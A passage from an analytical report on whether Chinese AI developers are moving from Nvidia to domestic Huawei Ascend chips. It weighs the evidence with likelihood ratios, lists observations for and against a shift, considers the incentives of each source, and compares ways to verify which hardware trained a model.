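A single model trained on non-Nvidia chips is very weak evidence that the balance is shifting, because China has enough chips for one training run whether or not it is. Laboratories' decision to train on these chips is strong evidence only if they could have used Nvidia chips instead.

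The absence of an expected observation is also evidence. With the same figures, if fewer than three laboratories had freely chosen domestic chips by the end of 2028, the chance of a shift would fall from 20% to 14%.

Readers can multiply likelihood ratios only when the observations are independent. Five independent training runs on 50,000 cards each, with a ratio of 1.2 per run, would have a combined ratio of about 2.5 and raise the chance from 20% to 38%. Later runs add much less if their developers reuse the first developer's software and draw on the same stock of old chips.

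### Seven observations, strongest first

The thresholds below are judgements, set high enough that China would be unlikely to reach them without a real change in supply or in developers' preferences.

| Observation | Threshold | Reading in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising domestic output | Huawei makes more than 6% of Nvidia's computing power in a year, and teardowns find Chinese memory | Below 4%, much of it with foreign memory |
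| Growing share of training on domestic chips | Half of the computing for China's ten largest new models, while Nvidia chips are on offer | Nvidia still dominates, and developers have little choice |
| Narrower gap in the largest runs | A run on domestic chips within a factor of ten of the largest known American run | A factor of about 50 |
| Less rented Nvidia capacity, with no slowdown | Rentals halve and leading developers keep their pace for two releases | Releases are slowing |
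| Repeated frontier runs | Three developers each pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3 within a year, on newly made chips | None documented |
| Falling prices and waiting times | Waits of under three months for two quarters, without new Nvidia imports | Waits of over a year and higher prices |
| Exports of Ascend systems | One foreign buyer gets 10,000 current chips while Chinese buyers wait less than three months | Huawei has shelved its global sales plans |

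**Output** ranks first because it adds directly to China's computing power. The 6% is the upper end of the range Epoch AI considers plausible for 2026. Teardown firms could examine an Ascend 950DT within weeks of buying one, but a reliable figure for a full year won't be available until early the following year. A supplier could provide an unusual sample, so the firms should buy chips from several sources on different dates.

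Memory makers' revenue is easy to misread. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026) reports that CXMT's revenue rose 613% from a year earlier to 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. The company credited more capacity, a faster start-up of its factories and higher prices for DRAM, the type of memory from which HBM is built. HBM is only a small part of CXMT's production, so the increase is weak evidence about Ascend chips.

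Domestic chips' share of training differs from their share of sales. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese market by July 2026, while Nvidia still led in frontier training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them. That prediction would be wrong if they preferred domestic chips even when Western ones were available.

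Developers' use of non-Nvidia chips can't yet show that they prefer them, because they have little choice. Nvidia's fourth-quarter outlook assumes no revenue from data-centre computing in China (Chen, 2026, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*). DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*), but this will be evidence of a preference only if Nvidia chips are available by then. If Beijing releases the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong, developers' orders over the following months will be more informative.

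Only the developers know where all their training takes place, though outsiders can learn something from technical papers within months of a release. According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), the final run may take a fifth or less of a project's computing power, so a company that does only that run on Ascend could be using domestic chips for 20% or less of the project's computing.

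**The largest runs** are hard to compare because American developers publish little, but satellite images show the growth of single sites within weeks or months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) put the site of that name at 1.475 million H100-equivalents in late November. Huawei's site at Horinger therefore has about 5.5% of Colossus 2's capacity, down from the 7% that Epoch AI calculated earlier that month. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, still less than a tenth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

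A new data center can be half empty, however, and a developer can inflate the size of a training run by using huge amounts of poor data, which adds computation without improving the model.

Rented capacity offers the quickest test, because existing suppliers need US licences by 17 February 2027. Moonshot, which rents most of its chips and prefers foreign suppliers, released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. At that pace, its next major model would arrive in January 2027. According to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), Kimi K4 may not appear until mid-2027 if Moonshot loses all its foreign capacity.

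Cloud companies and US licensing officials could observe the rentals, while anyone can follow the releases. But developers that lose computing capacity in one place can look for it elsewhere. Moonshot reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell capacity in Indonesia but is renting more in Europe and plans talks about training on Chinese chips, according to *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳威睿, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of press reports. Developers can also make a delay less visible by releasing smaller models. When Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with about 750 billion.

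**Repeated frontier runs** on Chinese chips would be evidence that China has enough of them, as well as the engineering skill to train on them. Cunningham estimates that pre-training Kimi K3 took a little over twice as much computation as LongCat-2.0. A laboratory could do a final run of that size on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs in about seven weeks, but the whole project, including experiments, would need 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips for much of a year. Three such projects at once would need 150,000 to 300,000, and Huawei will make only about 320,000 in 2026.

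Readers could count such runs within weeks of each release, as long as they count only pre-training from scratch. Shen's June 2026 list of five models trained on local chips included an image model alongside LongCat-2.0. Huawei could also send the same engineers to all three developers, which would make the runs weaker evidence of whether others can manage without help.

**Prices and waiting times** change within weeks, and buyers and resellers see them first. Huawei's 60% price rise points to scarcity. But the 950DT has no authoritative price, so outsiders would need to see actual contracts to confirm a fall. Prices could also fall without any increase in Huawei's output if Beijing let in more H200s or subsidised Ascend purchases.

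**Exports** rank last because governments can arrange them for diplomatic reasons. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei put the rollout on hold in September. A showcase cluster abroad would be weak evidence of a shift while Chinese customers were still waiting for chips. Customs data and foreign buyers would reveal a change within a month or two.

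### Observations that would count against a shift

| Observation | Threshold | Who could see it, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed models | Two leading developers miss planned dates by three months and name computing power as the cause | Anyone, within a quarter |
| Rationed services | A developer limits paying customers for a month for lack of chips | Customers, at once |
| Return to Nvidia | A developer moves pre-training from domestic chips back to Nvidia's | Employees and suppliers, often months before the public |
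| Smuggling at high prices | Chinese buyers pay 50% more than buyers abroad, and volumes don't fall | Resellers within weeks, prosecutors after months or years |

Of these observations, delays are closest to reaching their threshold. GLM-5.5 may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, and Tencent has said its next model will be late. Cornelißen points out that the information about Z.ai and Moonshot comes from insiders. One insider partly blamed American companies' measures against distillation, which were becoming "more and more effective", so a shortage of chips may explain only part of the delay. A company could also blame export controls for delays caused by its own engineering problems.

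There is no clear case of rationing yet. The closest sign is Alibaba's statement, reported in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), that its cloud business will grow more slowly over the coming year and return to its earlier pace in 2028. Temporary usage limits can be misleading, since a popular launch can overwhelm even a company with plenty of chips.

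DeepSeek's reported return to Nvidia chips for R2 in 2025 would have met the third threshold. More recently, ByteDance and other companies found that they could train models by linking large numbers of Nvidia chips made for desktop computers, according to three people cited in Liu's *Nvidia's Desktop Chips Become China's Fallback for AI Training*. A company with enough good domestic accelerators would have little reason to do this. But Liu doesn't establish that any of these companies first tried to train the same models on Ascend.

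The price and volume of smuggled Nvidia chips have to be considered together. If volume falls and prices rise, enforcement is probably working. If both fall, Chinese buyers may need Nvidia less, which would be evidence of a shift. The gap between prices in China and abroad can also widen for reasons outside China. Nanos and colleagues write that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, which could lower prices abroad.

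Counts of smuggling cases will be hard to compare over time because the United States is adding export-control officers abroad, and more officers will probably find more cases even if smuggling declines. It is increasing their number from 8 in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026, and plans to have 65 a year later if Congress approves the money (정, 2026, *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*).

### Who gains from which answer

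Most of the people who could supply this evidence have a stake in it. A motive to make a claim weakens it by raising the chance of hearing it when it is false. Suppose 90% of developers that trained on domestic chips say so, and 30% of those that didn't make a misleading claim to the same effect. The likelihood ratio is 3. If official pressure raises the 30% to 60%, the ratio falls to 1.5. (These figures are invented too.)

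Huawei and DeepSeek both benefit from showing that Ascend chips work. Shan and Patel (2026) argue in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, a SemiAnalysis article, that Huawei has no frontier laboratory to prove its chips, while DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs. DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its software tools on 30 September, and Shan and Patel expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. Because both companies would gain from a positive result, a joint announcement about V5 would need detailed measurements to support it.

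In late November, China Telecom went further than a press release and livestreamed its training system for three days, showing the real-time status of more than 8,000 Ascend cards. The broadcast is decent evidence that a large cluster was running, but viewers saw only what the company chose to display and couldn't check which model the cards were training.

Leaked statements are harder to stage. In a transcript that circulated in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equal to some 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Bloomberg reported that the leak frustrated Liang, so it was probably not a publicity exercise, although he still had reason to impress investors. By Cunningham's estimates, 16,000 Ascend 950DTs used for nothing else would need about five months for the final training run of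 a model like Kimi K3.

In Washington, low estimates of Huawei's output help officials who defend the existing controls, and evidence of smuggling helps those who want new ones. Feith's Senate testimony, published by the Hudson Institute, used an estimate of Huawei's 2026 output whose upper end is less than half of Epoch AI's median. The lower estimate may be right, but readers should look for a higher one before relying on it.

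Nvidia gains from the belief that Chinese chips are already good enough, which makes export controls look pointless, and from the belief that smuggling is rare, which makes the controls look sufficient. American AI developers gain if officials think Chinese competitors depend on distillation and smuggled chips. Beijing wants to appear self-sufficient in negotiations, while Chinese companies that want more H200s have reason to stress their shortages.

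Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. For example, a Global Times article meant to celebrate Chinese chips reported that MiniMax lacked computing power, even though the newspaper is state-run.

### What stronger proof would require

Outsiders still disagree about which chip the best-documented run used. Cunningham concludes from Meituan's remark about memory that it was the older Ascend 910B, while most others settled on the 910C. Researchers have proposed several ways for developers to prove such details, mostly so that governments could check each other's compliance with a future AI treaty.

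| Proposal | What the developer would have to provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed training records | Fingerprints of the data, code and checkpoints, signed by the chips during the run | Outsiders must trust whoever controls the signing keys |
| Third-party audit | Saved checkpoints, data, code and time on the same cluster | Exposes trade secrets |
| Full accounting of computation | Records for every chip the company owns or rents | A hidden cluster would escape it |
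| Purpose-built hardware | A cluster of new chips with built-in monitoring | Can't verify runs on existing chips |
| Shared control of the run | A cryptographic key for an outside party | Gives that party a veto |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported test results as easy to obtain within a year but warns that they provide very little confidence on their own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification so that the process does not depend on any single method.

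**Signed records** rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. If anyone alters a file, its hash changes. A protected part of the hardware calculates the hashes during training and signs them with a secret key. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Nvidia's H100 already has keys fused in at manufacture and can prove to a remote user which software it is running.

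That feature protects cloud customers' data. It would need to be much stronger to withstand a government with physical access to the chip, although the gap is narrowing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects a version for AI treaties to take one to four years, and leaves open whether existing chips can be made secure enough. A run on Ascend would also be harder to trust because Huawei, which benefits from a positive result, would presumably issue the keys.

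**An audit** could rerun parts of the training. The auditor picks random stretches of the run, loads the checkpoint saved at the start of each, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. Ten one-hour stretches would take about 1.2% of the computation in a 35-day run such as LongCat-2.0. If a fifth of the run had really taken place on other hardware, and a rerun always exposed this, the chance of catching it would be:

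1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

An exact match would be good evidence about the chips, because different hardware tends to round numbers differently. Getting one requires software that gives identical results each time, which Meituan says it used. Meituan would also need to have kept enough checkpoints and a record of the exact order of its training data, and to let an outsider use tens of thousands of accelerators for ten hours.

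**Accounting for all computation** matters when a developer claims to have trained a model without Nvidia chips, because proof that an Ascend cluster did some of the training doesn't rule out that Nvidia chips did the rest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes systems that would track every chip's FLOP and prevent double counting, in order to prove that a company did not perform certain operations. Under such a system, a Chinese developer would have to disclose any smuggled or rented chips, which is the information it has most reason to hide.

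Purpose-built hardware could record how much computation and data a training run used, and how many parameters the model had, according to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). If such hardware were scarce, developers could use it only to test the finished model, which would not help verify claims about the chips used for training.

**Shared control** would be the most far-reaching option because every party would have to approve a training run with a cryptographic signature before it could start. Governments might accept this under a treaty that limits large training runs. A company that only wants to prove which chips it used would get most of the benefit from an audit, without giving anyone the power to stop its work.
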